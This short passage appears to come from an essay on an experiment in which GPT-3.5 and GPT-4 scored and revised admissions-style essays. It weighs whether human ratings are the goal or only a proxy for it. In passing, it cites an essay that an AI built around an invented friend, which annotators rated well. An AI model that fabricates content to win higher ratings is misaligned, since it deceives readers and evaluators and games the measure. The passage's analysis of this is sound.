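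If human ratings are the target, GPT-3.5's scores in the 2024 essay experiment clearly diverged from human judgment, provided that the annotators represent the intended readers. If ratings are a proxy, the result is strong evidence of divergence, but admissions officers with more time might have judged the revisions differently. The two views differ more over GPT-4, whose scores stayed closer to the human ones. On the first view, its feedback loop did fairly well, but on the second, an essay built around an invented friend is a failure even if every annotator liked it.
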